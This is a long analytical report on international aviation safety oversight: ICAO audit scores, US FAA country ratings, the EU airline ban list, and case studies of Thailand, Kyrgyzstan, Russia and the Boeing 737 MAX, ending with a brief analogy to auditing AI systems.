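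According to ICAO, 133 of the 187 states it has audited since 1999 have an effective implementation (EI) score of at least 60 per cent, and 86 of those reach 75 per cent. The remaining 54 states score below 60 per cent.

The gains since 2014 are also uneven:

| Critical element | EI in 2014 (%) | EI in 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
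| Authority and its functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of operators | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores for the first five elements, which cover what a state sets up, rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the last three, which cover what it does. The contrast is sharper in Western and Central Africa, where the score for basic aviation law reached 82.6 per cent in 2024 but the score for resolving safety issues only 35.7 per cent. Governments have to pay inspectors every year, whereas a law can be passed once. ICAO calls the shortage of staff the main obstacle to effective oversight. It found that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities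 can recruit and keep enough qualified people, and that 35 per cent have no effective way of funding them.

The lowest score, 57.14 per cent, is for resolving safety issues. This score matters most for the claim that national authorities impose the penalties that ICAO cannot. About 40 per cent of states have not put in place procedures for graduated penalties, such as fines, restrictions or suspensions, against airlines that fail to correct problems in time. Almost 60 per cent lack a working process for taking action in the case of airports, and 49 per cent lack effective authority to make air navigation service providers resolve safety issues.

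Some of these authorities may still punish operators despite having no written procedure for doing so. But authorities in many countries may seldom use their legal power to punish, in which case operators there must either have other reasons to comply or comply less.

Accident investigation scores only 56.1 per cent, against 82.5 per cent for airworthiness. The late start of its audits cannot fully explain the gap, because ICAO began auditing air navigation services in the same year, and their score rose by 9.5 points between 2014 and 2024, while accident investigation gained 2.6. Only 44 per cent of states have set up an independent investigation authority, and fewer than a quarter have a proper training programme for investigators.

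ICAO sees "the positive effect of USOAP" in its repeat audits, but the results are mixed. From 2014 to 2024, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. Across all these audits, the average gain was 4.94 points, but 44 per cent showed a decline. In the 2022–2024 audits alone, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, an average loss of about 0.2 points overall.

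The world average could still rise because states also gain points between audits. Validation missions mostly re-examine questions that a state has already failed, so they tend to raise its score, whereas a full audit can also uncover new failures. ICAO chooses states for repeat audits partly because it is worried about them, so they are not a representative sample. The large falls do show that oversight can deteriorate after a good result, which makes long gaps between audits risky. These score changes do not show whether a higher score means fewer accidents.

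### States that ICAO has not reached

ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. For Afghanistan and Iraq it has only reviewed documents, which does not produce an effective implementation (EI) score. These gaps affect few travellers, because the 187 audited states oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. Old results are probably a bigger problem. ICAO carried out activities in only 159 states after it moved to continuous monitoring, which suggests that its information on the other 28 audited states comes from audits more than a decade old.

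Governments can also postpone audits. States had ten activities postponed from 2022 to 2024, which ICAO describes as a significant increase. The Assembly has urged members to accept scheduled audits unless they have compelling reasons not to, but ICAO cannot send a team into a country that refuses it. ICAO asks for 120 days' notice of a postponement and invites states that give less to reimburse the costs it cannot recover. It lists postponements and the reasons for them in a plan that only member states can see. The problem is worse for security audits, about 30 per cent of which states ask to postpone.

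ICAO can put pressure on a state without visiting it. Under the memorandum of understanding, a state must answer a mandatory information request, which ICAO can use to demand documents about the state's safety oversight. If the state does not answer properly or on time, ICAO can issue a finding or, where the facts justify it, a significant safety concern (SSC). ICAO sent such requests to four states from 2022 to 2024 and closed all four satisfactorily. An advisory group proposed sending information requests, possibly followed by an SSC, to states that postpone or cancel audits, and ICAO has since covered the proposal in its audit manual.

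## How other governments and companies penalise a failed audit

An unfavourable ICAO finding has little effect on a state until others act on it. Other governments can keep the state's airlines out, and companies can decline to work with them. These market-access penalties require no fine or court case, because under the Chicago Convention a foreign airline needs a government's permission to run scheduled services into its country, and the government can refuse. The two best-known schemes are those of the United States, which rates countries, and the EU, which bans airlines.

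### The US rating of countries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its International Aviation Safety Assessment in August 1992, more than six years before ICAO's mandatory audits began. Two-thirds of the foreign authorities in the first assessments did not meet their oversight duties under the Chicago Convention, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

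The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and in Category 2 if it does not. An assessment usually takes a week. Experts in flight operations, maintenance and aviation law go through a checklist with officials from the country's aviation authority and examine a sample of records. They may visit an airline, but only to see how the authority deals with it. The checklist covers the same eight critical elements as ICAO's audits, and a country that falls short on any of them goes into Category 2. Before publishing a failure, the FAA invites the authority to final discussions, where it can present its corrections.

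A Category 2 rating mainly stops airlines from expanding their US service. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, airlines that already serve the United States may continue, but only at the level of service they had at the time of the assessment. An airline with one daily flight to New York, for example, cannot add a second, and an airline with no US service cannot start any. The same limits apply to code-sharing, so a US airline cannot begin selling seats on a Category 2 airline's flights under its own flight number.

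An IASA rating does not restrict an airline's domestic flights or its flights to countries other than the United States, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013). It has a wider effect only if other governments and companies choose to follow it.

The FAA applies ICAO's standards but does its own auditing, so the two can reach different conclusions. ICAO examines every annex that deals with safety, while the FAA examines only the three on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, which leaves out airports and air traffic management. ICAO reports a percentage, whereas the FAA gives only a pass or a fail. The FAA may supplement or replace its visit with other reliable information. This could include ICAO's audit results, but the policy does not oblige the FAA to follow them.

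The FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or carry a US partner's code. It drops a country after four years without such links or much contact between the two authorities. It sometimes rates countries that ICAO has not audited. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from April of that year, puts the shared aviation authority of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. One of the six is Dominica, which ICAO has never audited.

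### The EU's list of banned airlines

The EU Air Safety List names airlines that may not fly to, from or over the EU. The European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has certified. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), it considers three kinds of evidence:

- **The airline's safety record.** This includes accidents that point to deeper problems, bans by other countries, and the results of ramp inspections, which are spot checks of foreign aircraft at European airports.
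- **The airline's response.** An airline counts against itself if it answers enquiries late or evasively, or submits a poor plan for correcting a serious deficiency.
- **The national authority's ability and willingness to supervise.** Here the Commission must pay particular attention to ICAO's audits and the corrective action plans that follow them. It also considers whether another state has refused or revoked permission for any of the country's airlines.

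The regulation takes its safety standards from the Chicago Convention, its annexes and, where it applies, EU law. It also names ICAO's audits as evidence, so it uses ICAO's work more directly than the US policy does. But a bad audit does not automatically trigger a ban, and the Commission can act without a bad audit. In April 2022, the banned airlines included Iraqi Airways (European Commission, 2022), although ICAO had only ever reviewed documents for Iraq.

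Countries treat each other's bans as evidence, so penalties can spread. This makes a first ban more damaging, and other countries may copy a mistaken one before anyone corrects it.

The Commission can open a case on an airline itself or at the request of a member state. National authorities and EASA must pass on relevant information. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, the airline may read the documents, comment in writing and present its case in person to the Commission and the EU Air Safety Committee, which normally meets two or three times a year. If an airline clearly poses a serious risk, the Commission can ban it provisionally and must then take the case to the committee within ten working days. A member state can also impose an emergency ban on its own territory.

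The Commission decides on a ban, and each member state enforces it within its borders. Eurocontrol has no power to stop an aircraft, but it can help inform the authorities that do. According to the recitals of the June 2026 update, which appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026), it gave the Commission statistics on the alert messages that its systems generate about banned airlines.

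The June 2026 update left 154 airlines banned, according to *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* in The Brussels Times. The table compares that figure with the Commission's count from April 2022 and one from November 2009 on Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation.

| | November 2009 | April 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries listed for poor oversight | 15 | 15 | 16 |
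| Banned airlines from those countries | At least 228 | 90 | 126 |
| Banned Russian airlines | | 21 | 22 |
| Other individually banned airlines | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | At least 233 | 117 | 154 |

The number of banned airlines is a poor measure of how much unsafe flying the EU prevents. The number of countries on the EU's list has hardly changed since 2009, while the number of airlines from them has fallen by more than half and then risen again. When the Commission bans all of a country's airlines, the total depends on how many companies hold certificates in that country, and the Commission may not know the details of each one. Some of the banned airlines are also tiny. Air Express Algeria, the only addition in June 2026, flies small turboprops and business jets (Le360, *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns*, 2026).

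Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines had been on the list since the first edition in 2006, left it in the same update. As part of the effort to end the ban, its aviation authority suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Foreign pressure seems to have led the authority to use enforcement power it already had. But the ban lasted twenty years, which suggests that Kyrgyzstan could tolerate losing access to Europe for a long time.

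### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand depends on foreign visitors and had more to lose. The FAA rated it Category 2 in 1996, raised it to Category 1 in 1997, and confirmed that rating in 2001 and 2008, according to AviationPros' *FAA Announces Revised Safety Rating for the Kingdom of Thailand* (2015). In 2008, according to AeroSafety World, Thailand was among the states that let the public see only a one-page chart of their ICAO audit results. Its safety problems became public in 2015.

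| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO audits Thailand |
| March 2015 | ICAO warns Thailand about its safety regulation |
| June 2015 | ICAO publishes a significant safety concern (SSC) |
| July 2015 | The FAA reassesses Thailand and finds that it does not meet ICAO standards |
| 28 October 2015 | Talks between the FAA and Thailand end |
| 1 December 2015 | The FAA lowers Thailand to Category 2 |
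| 2017 | Thailand resolves the SSC |
| November 2024 | The FAA begins a new assessment, which produces 36 findings |
| 10–12 March 2025 | The FAA makes its final check |
| 22 or 23 April 2025 | The FAA restores Category 1 |

JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) describes a warning in March and publication in June, which fits ICAO's usual 90-day delay before it publishes a significant safety concern (SSC). The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (2025) dates the final step, the FAA's reinstatement of Thailand's Category 1 rating, to 22 April, while ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) gives 23 April.

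The FAA had 33 concerns in 2015, including a shortage of staff, according to the Thai transport minister (quoted in 10 Magazine, 2015). *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) also mentions problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. Thai officials acknowledged that the industry had grown too fast for its regulators to keep up, according to *Thailand's aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (CBS News, 2015). ICAO finds the same weakness in many other states.

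The US downgrade had almost no immediate effect on flights. Thai Airways had ended its last US service, from Bangkok to Los Angeles via Seoul, in late October, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* (2015). The downgrade froze Thai services at their existing level, which was already zero. Three days after the announcement, economists at a Thai bank predicted a limited impact (Srisamran and Kantaumong (2015), in *FAA has downgraded Thailand’s aviation safety rating to Category 2*).

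The bigger threat was that other governments would also restrict Thai airlines. Bangkok Post's *FAA downgrades Thai aviation* (2015) warned of possible bans around the world, and some Asian governments apparently did limit Thai airlines because of the US rating. When Thailand regained Category 1, its transport minister said Thai airlines would be able to add flights to countries that rely on the FAA's assessment, such as Japan and South Korea, according to Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Thailand’s Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*. For airlines that did not fly to the United States, limits on routes to Tokyo and Seoul were probably the more expensive part of the penalty.

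Airlines in the Gulf and East Asia also turned down individual Thai pilots because of the Category 2 rating, according to the Thai Examiner. The rating measured the Thai authority's supervision rather than pilots' skill, but a foreign employer could reasonably wonder how carefully that authority had issued a pilot's licence.

Thailand resolved the SSC in about two years but stayed in Category 2 for more than seven years after that. ICAO's approval did not bind the FAA, which Thailand had to satisfy separately. The new US assessment took only about five months, so most of the delay came before it. Waiting for an appointment does not fully explain the delay, because the FAA still found 36 things to correct. To fix them, the Thai authority revised its regulations and worked with the industry.

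These dates make it plausible that foreign pressure drove the reforms, though Thailand also had its own reasons to want safe airlines. The dates do not show which penalty mattered most, because ICAO's public warning, the US rating and the limits in Asia overlapped.

United Airlines could have flown to Bangkok throughout Thailand's time in Category 2, which restricted only Thai airlines. I am therefore somewhat sceptical that its return in October 2025, after more than 11 years, shows renewed confidence in Thai safety, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *CAAT Welcomes United Airlines’ Inaugural Flight from Los Angeles to Bangkok* (2025) suggests. The upgrade may have helped indirectly by letting United put its code on connecting Thai flights.

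### Pressure from companies and passengers

US airlines that penalise a foreign code-share partner are acting partly under a government rule and not only as private companies. A US airline may not sell seats on a Category 2 airline's new route, even if it wants to. The FAA also regularly audits arrangements under which a foreign airline carries a US code, even for flights entirely outside the United States.

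Airlines also audit one another through their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) examines how an airline manages and runs its operations, which ICAO does not do. IATA requires its members to pass, and an airline can use its place on the IOSA register to reassure possible partners. An airline that fails therefore risks losing business as well as membership. The effect on airlines' behaviour is harder to establish. Registered airlines might have fewer accidents only because well-run airlines are the most likely to apply and pass.

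Insurers have a motive to charge an airline more, or refuse it cover, when its home country's aviation authority is weak. But premiums also depend on the value of the fleet, the routes and past claims, so a rise after a bad audit would not by itself show that the audit caused it, let alone that the airline became safer in response.

European law gives ticket sellers a more definite reason to avoid banned airlines. Sellers must tell passengers which airline will operate each flight. Suppose a traveller books a journey from Paris that ends with a connecting flight outside Europe, and the EU then bans the airline operating that connection. The seller must offer a refund or another route, even though the connecting flight never enters EU airspace. A banned airline can therefore lose customers on routes where the EU has no power to ground it.

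Passengers also say they would avoid banned airlines. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) summarises a survey in which only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would go ahead with booking an airline on the list. But only 12 per cent check the list before flying, so most depend on someone else to tell them. Some may also fly with a banned airline, whatever they said in the survey, if it is the only one serving their destination.

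Lessors, which own aircraft and rent them out, seem to have the most power over airlines because they can take the aircraft back. Events in Russia tested that power on a very large scale.

### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

About 70 per cent of the Russian airline fleet belonged to foreign companies when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Aviacionline's *European Commission adds 21 Russian airlines to its black list*. European states closed their airspace to Russian airlines. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2022) records that Russia closed its own airspace to airlines from 36 states on 28 February. Western governments then demanded that lessors end their contracts and Russian airlines return the aircraft.

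Ireland and Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, withdrew the planes' airworthiness certificates, which under the Chicago Convention should have grounded them. On 14 March, Russia allowed airlines to put the aircraft on its own register, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adds 21 Russian airlines to EU Air Safety List*. The Convention does not let an aircraft be validly registered in two states at once. President Vladimir Putin had authorised Russian airworthiness certificates for the aircraft, which kept domestic services running and made the aircraft harder to recover (KTVZ's *EU blacklists 21 Russian airlines over ‘serious safety concerns’*).

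On 11 April 2022, the EU added 21 Russian airlines, including Aeroflot, to its list of banned carriers, and it later added another. EU Neighbours East reports that the Commission called Russia's re-registration of foreign-owned aircraft a clear breach of the Chicago Convention. ICAO issued a significant safety concern (SSC) against Russia over the same practice, and Russia still had an open SSC at the end of 2024. In June 2026, 22 Russian airlines were still banned.

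These penalties had little immediate effect on Russia. Its airlines had already lost access to European airspace in February, so the April ban stopped no flights. The ban may matter later, because an airline on the list would still have to satisfy the Commission about safety if the political restrictions ended. But in 2022, Russia could keep hundreds of aircraft flying at home by breaking the rules, whereas obeying them would have meant losing much of its fleet without regaining any European routes. Thailand, by contrast, had a reason to comply, because its airlines could expect more foreign flights if its aviation authority improved.

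The lessors' power also depended on where the aircraft were. Russian airlines had leased more than 500 jets from Western owners, and authorities abroad seized 78 jets, according to AIN's *European Commission Blacklists 21 Russian Airlines* (2022). A lessor can repossess an aircraft that lands in a cooperative country, but its contract is of little use if the airline's government shields the airline and the aircraft stays at home.

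Russia is unusual, because few governments would accept near-total isolation from Western aviation for the sake of a war. But threats to close a market have the same limits elsewhere. They influence only those who still have access or hope to get it, and a government that has already used the threat for another purpose can't use it again for safety.

### Strong states judging weak ones

The United States and the EU can impose these penalties because airlines want access to their large markets. A small country could rate the FAA, but its rating would matter to few American airlines. This leads to the objection that powerful states judge weaker ones and may favour their own airlines or punish political opponents. Blumenkron warns that governments could use ICAO's audit information for economic or political advantage, a use the audit programme's principles forbid.

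Some evidence suggests that politics can influence these penalties. In December 2019, the FAA (2019) announced that "the Venezuelan regime" did not comply with ICAO standards, an oddly political phrase for a technical finding. When the EU listed Russian airlines, AIN described the listing as another move to sanction Moscow. The EU transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, later insisted that it was "not another sanction", according to Travel Tomorrow. The EU also treats its own airlines differently. When inspections find problems at a European airline, member states take corrective and enforcement measures themselves and inform the Commission.

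The US test is so strict that the FAA could apply it selectively. A country must satisfy all eight elements, yet the average state fails nearly a third of ICAO's questions. A thorough assessor could probably justify a Category 2 rating for many countries. Ratings therefore depend heavily on which countries the FAA chooses to examine and how severely it judges the results.

Defenders can reply that Washington and Brussels apply minimum standards that states adopted together through ICAO, which also audits the FAA. The ratings do not look like simple protectionism either. In April 2025, the FAA had China in Category 1 despite its rivalry with the United States, and Bangladesh in Category 2, although Bangladesh hardly threatens the business of American airlines. ICAO had also published its own concern about Thailand before the FAA acted.

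This reply is fairly convincing on commercial motive but less so on unequal power. Poorer states fail more often largely because they cannot afford enough inspectors, and a ban does not fund more. The EU recognises this to some extent, and EASA runs technical assistance projects in countries whose airlines are on the list. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes import bans on AI products from uncertified jurisdictions, partly modelled on ICAO, and calls for safeguards against political use of the certifying body.

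A government that considers its rating unfair has few remedies. Its airlines can put their case to the Commission before a European ban, and its officials can argue with the FAA in the final discussions, but in both cases the body that hears the argument also makes the decision. The government could also take the dispute to the ICAO Council, where cases move slowly.

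## Whether audits made national oversight better and flying safer

ICAO credits its audits with making flying safer. For that to be true, the audits must have raised states' scores, the higher scores must reflect better oversight, and the better oversight must have prevented accidents. There is good evidence that scores rose. It is less clear that oversight improved to the same extent, and there is little evidence that the audits prevented accidents.

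### Scores before and after the audits

The fastest gains came early. By 2004, ICAO had audited 152 states and returned to check what they had corrected. According to Blumenkron, their average shortfall in implementing safety oversight fell from 29.3 per cent at the first audit to 13.3 per cent at the follow-up. Part of this fall may come from the method, because auditors who return to check known problems are more likely to record corrections than new failures. But self-reporting had achieved little for decades, so states seem unlikely to have fixed so much in a few years without the audits.

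Later gains were smaller and very uneven. For each region, the table shows the average of ICAO's eight critical-element scores. The last column shows the change in one of these scores, the resolution of safety issues.

| Region | Average in 2014 (%) | Average in 2024 (%) | Change (points) | Change in resolving safety issues (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 42 | 61 | +19 | +14 |
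| Western and Central Africa | 44 | 63 | +19 | +7 |
| Middle East | 65 | 75 | +10 | +7 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 72 | 77 | +5 | +1 |
| Asia and Pacific | 61 | 66 | +5 | +1 |
| South America | 70 | 73 | +3 | −1 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 67 | 66 | −1 | −7 |

ICAO audited states in every region, so the audits alone cannot explain why the two African regions gained so much more than the others. These regions started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve. They also received special help. Blumenkron describes a safety plan for Africa that the ICAO Council adopted with about $3.8 million for its first phase, and notes that Africa was the main focus of the World Bank's aviation funding. Donors learned from the audits what needed fixing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the audits from that of the money.

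### Whether a higher score means better oversight

An authority can raise its audit score by passing laws and writing manuals without inspecting operators any better. A good test would therefore compare the scores with something ICAO's auditors do not assess.

Ramp inspections at European airports give a fairly close measure of whether oversight and safety improved. Inspectors check up to 53 items, including pilots' licences, safety equipment and the condition of the aircraft. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) uses a ratio that rises with the number and seriousness of the problems they find. The worldwide average ratio fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in February 2018. Airlines from countries on the EU's air safety list did worse than average, and those from countries that later left the list had improved.

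These figures suggest that foreign airlines became more careful, but they probably exaggerate the improvement. A ban removes the worst airlines from European airports, and the European Commission notes that other airlines with poor standards stay away to avoid an investigation. In a hypothetical example, inspectors check ten airlines equally often. Nine have a ratio of 0.6 and one has a ratio of 6, so the average is 1.14. If the EU bans the worst airline, the average drops to 0.6 even though no aircraft has become safer.

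The evaluation also includes case studies of Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia. In Kazakhstan, the EU ban made air safety a political priority for several years, and the authorities kept reforming their oversight until the EU lifted the ban. This is fairly persuasive evidence that outside pressure can change how an authority works. However, the Commission chose all three countries from those that had left the list, so the case studies can't show how often a ban leads to reform. By June 2018, the airlines of seven countries had left the list, while several countries listed in 2006 were still on it.

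### Whether fewer aircraft crashed because of the audits

ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with a projection:

projected accidents in a year = lowest accident rate in 1975–1999 × air traffic in that year

If the lowest rate had been two fatal accidents per million flights, for example, ICAO would project 60 fatal accidents for a year with 30 million flights. The projection grows with traffic, but the actual number of fatal accidents has fallen, so the gap between the two is now wide.

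Even using the lowest earlier rate, the comparison assumes that without the audits flying would have become no safer after 1999 than in the best year before then. That is implausible, because aircraft, training and technology kept improving. The gap therefore reflects everything that made flying safer, and ICAO itself lists technology and other oversight measures among the causes.

*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) describes many of these other causes. Engines fail less often, pilots train in better simulators, and forecasters understand dangerous winds better. Investigators have also learned from past accidents. Devices that warn a crew when the ground is too close have almost eliminated accidents in which the pilots of an equipped aircraft unknowingly fly it into terrain while it is working normally. ICAO can take some credit for this, because its standards require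 many airliners to have such a device. But this favours the standards rather than the audits, and many airlines would probably have installed the devices without an audit of their national authority.

The change in the accident rate during the audits also doesn't clearly show that they made flying safer. ICAO carried out most of its first comprehensive round between 2005 and 2010. According to ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011), there were 119 accidents on 28.4 million scheduled flights in 2005 and 121 on 30.6 million in 2010, so the rate fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 per million flights. ICAO nonetheless says in the same report that the audits have "unquestionably contributed" to safety in every region.

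The rate did drop to 3.2 in 2012, according to ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2013). This could be a delayed effect of the audits, since a government needs years to recruit and train inspectors. But ICAO also credits a separate programme on runway safety, and a single good year may be partly luck.

Earlier figures show how much the trend differed between regions. The table gives fatal accidents per million scheduled departures, as reported by Blumenkron.

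| Region | 1995–1999 | 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| North America | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Middle East | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Over roughly the same period, the world rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8. Blumenkron calls this a reduction of just over 60 per cent, but it is 38 per cent. Blumenkron attributes the improvement partly to the audits, but the rate rose in Africa and the Middle East while ICAO was auditing states there too.

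Regional accident rates can also vary widely from year to year, because crashes are rare. IATA's figures show that Russia and its neighbours lost 8.6 Western-built jets per million flights in 2006, but none in 2005 or 2007. The problem is worse for a small country. At a rate of 0.8 fatal accidents per million flights, a country with 20,000 flights a year would expect one about every 62 years. If better oversight halved the risk, the country would expect one every 125 years, and nobody could detect the difference within a decade.

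### What the statistical studies add

Comparing many countries partly gets around this problem. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that countries complying with more of ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their commercial aviation. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) tested the relationship with negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that are usually low but occasionally very high, such as deaths in plane crashes. It again found a link between compliance and fatalities, but also found that fatality rates varied with a country's GDP and population.

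These results support the idea that compliance and safety go together, but they do not show that audits save lives. Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong pattern, but a government cannot use it to work out how many deaths a ten-point rise in its EI would prevent. Countries that can afford more inspectors can usually also afford newer aircraft and better airports, and GDP is only a rough measure of these advantages. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, raise a similar problem with early research on whether countries with more deferential cultures have more crashes, which had not controlled for GDP or severe weather.

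ICAO also found in 2011 that EI "was shown to correlate with accident rates", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, and in 2013 it called its audit results a "leading safety indicator". But a low score may help ICAO identify countries with a higher risk of accidents even if raising the score would not make their flights much safer.

Safety data are poorest where they are most needed. Oster and colleagues point out that for many airlines that have fatal accidents, nobody publishes the number of flights, so researchers cannot calculate reliable accident rates. Investigations are also less thorough for small aircraft and in remote areas. Barnett's *Moving Up* (2013) reports that fatality data for 2008–2012 showed improvement in the most advanced developing countries but not in the least developed ones. This is disappointing because the programme was intended to help the weakest authorities.

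There is even less evidence on whether US ratings or EU bans reduce accidents. The Commission's evaluation relies on interviews, surveys, case studies and inspection results. Most interviewees thought the bans had led other countries to improve their laws and oversight. They may well be right, but the interviews do not show how many accidents the bans prevented.

### Unable or unwilling to comply

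Legal scholars and political scientists have long disagreed about why states break international rules. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argue that states usually intend to keep their treaty commitments and fail mainly because rules are unclear, states lack capacity, or social and economic change takes time. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend reviewing states' performance, settling disputes about what the rules mean, and giving technical help. They consider sanctions costly and seldom effective. Their position is often called the management view.

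George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. They measure the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A treaty requiring France to license its pilots would achieve full compliance at once, because France would license them anyway. On their view, known as the enforcement view, deeper agreements need stronger penalties because states gain more by cheating on them.

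Much of the audit record fits the management view. ICAO blamed the slow progress it reported in 2004 mostly on a lack of resources, and in very few cases on a lack of political will. It also named eight states that had not submitted a plan to correct their deficiencies, including Djibouti, Nauru and the Central African Republic, and explained their failure to do so in the same way. The large gains in Africa, where states received extra help, also fit this view.

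But a government may leave its aviation authority short of inspectors either because it can't afford them or because it prefers to spend the money elsewhere, and an auditor sees the same shortage in both cases. ICAO also has a reason to describe its members' failures kindly, because it depends on their cooperation. Blumenkron argues that with so much assistance available, a state can hardly claim to be unable to improve, so it needs political will. On this account, publishing the audit results worked as "quasi-enforcement", particularly on governments that had not been committed to improving.

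The enforcement view better explains which tasks states neglect. Passing an aviation law is usually easy for a government, but making an airline correct a dangerous practice may mean grounding it, losing jobs and confronting its owners. This may be why states score much higher on legislation than on resolving safety issues. Staff shortages may also contribute, but scores for resolving safety issues have barely risen even as those for qualified staff have improved.

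The high scores of rich countries are also weaker evidence of ICAO's influence than they seem. Many of these countries had strong aviation authorities before 1999, and their experts help write the standards. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect such countries to comply with little outside pressure.

The record also cannot show what audits achieve without penalties, because the US ratings were already in place when ICAO began its mandatory audits. Penalties can also reduce a state's capacity to improve. The European Commission reports that banned airlines paid more for insurance and found it harder to raise money, and some interviewees said this made safety improvements hard to finance. Most plausibly, the threat of losing market access prompts a government to act, and the help it receives determines how quickly it can do so. Kazakhstan and Thailand both reformed under pressure, but a poorer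 country might have responded to the same pressure with a plan it could not fund.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is harder for the management view to explain, because the authority that approved it was among the best equipped in the world. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was pointing too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

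The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. US law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS and that the FAA had supervised Boeing poorly.

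Boeing had a financial reason to play down the differences between the 737 MAX and earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation.

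Other countries relied heavily on the FAA's approval. The authority in the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft normally leads the certification of the design, and other authorities examine selected points before accepting it. That reliance spread the FAA's mistake to every country whose airlines bought the aircraft.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It ordered changes to pilots' instructions but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. After the second crash, other authorities did not wait for the FAA:

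| Date in March 2019 | Action |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 11 March | China becomes the first country to ground the aircraft, and Indonesia follows |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU, among others, stop it from flying. The FAA says it sees no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada bans the aircraft, and the United States grounds it a few hours later |

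ICAO's audits had not detected any sign of this problem. The United States scored roughly 90 per cent in 2007, in its last full audit before the crashes, while the first 90 states audited in that round averaged 58 per cent. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, after that audit, so the auditors could not have examined how the FAA certified it.

A more recent audit might have missed the problem too. ICAO's auditors examine an authority's procedures, staff and records, but they do not repeat a manufacturer's safety analysis to check its assumptions. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds, and auditors could have found the file containing that assumption complete, signed and in order.

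Delegation makes this harder to detect. In October 2019, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded that FAA staff did not fully understand MCAS, so they could not assess it independently. An auditor who interviewed those staff would have been another step removed from the design. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and an audit every few years can't keep up with changes of this kind.

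This shows that a high audit score for an authority is weak evidence about any particular product it has approved. It does not disprove the link between audit scores and accidents, since one product can fail under an authority that does most of its work well. Similarly, a European AI body that only audited notified bodies could establish that a notified body had qualified staff and followed its procedures, and still not know whether the notified body had judged a particular AI system correctly.

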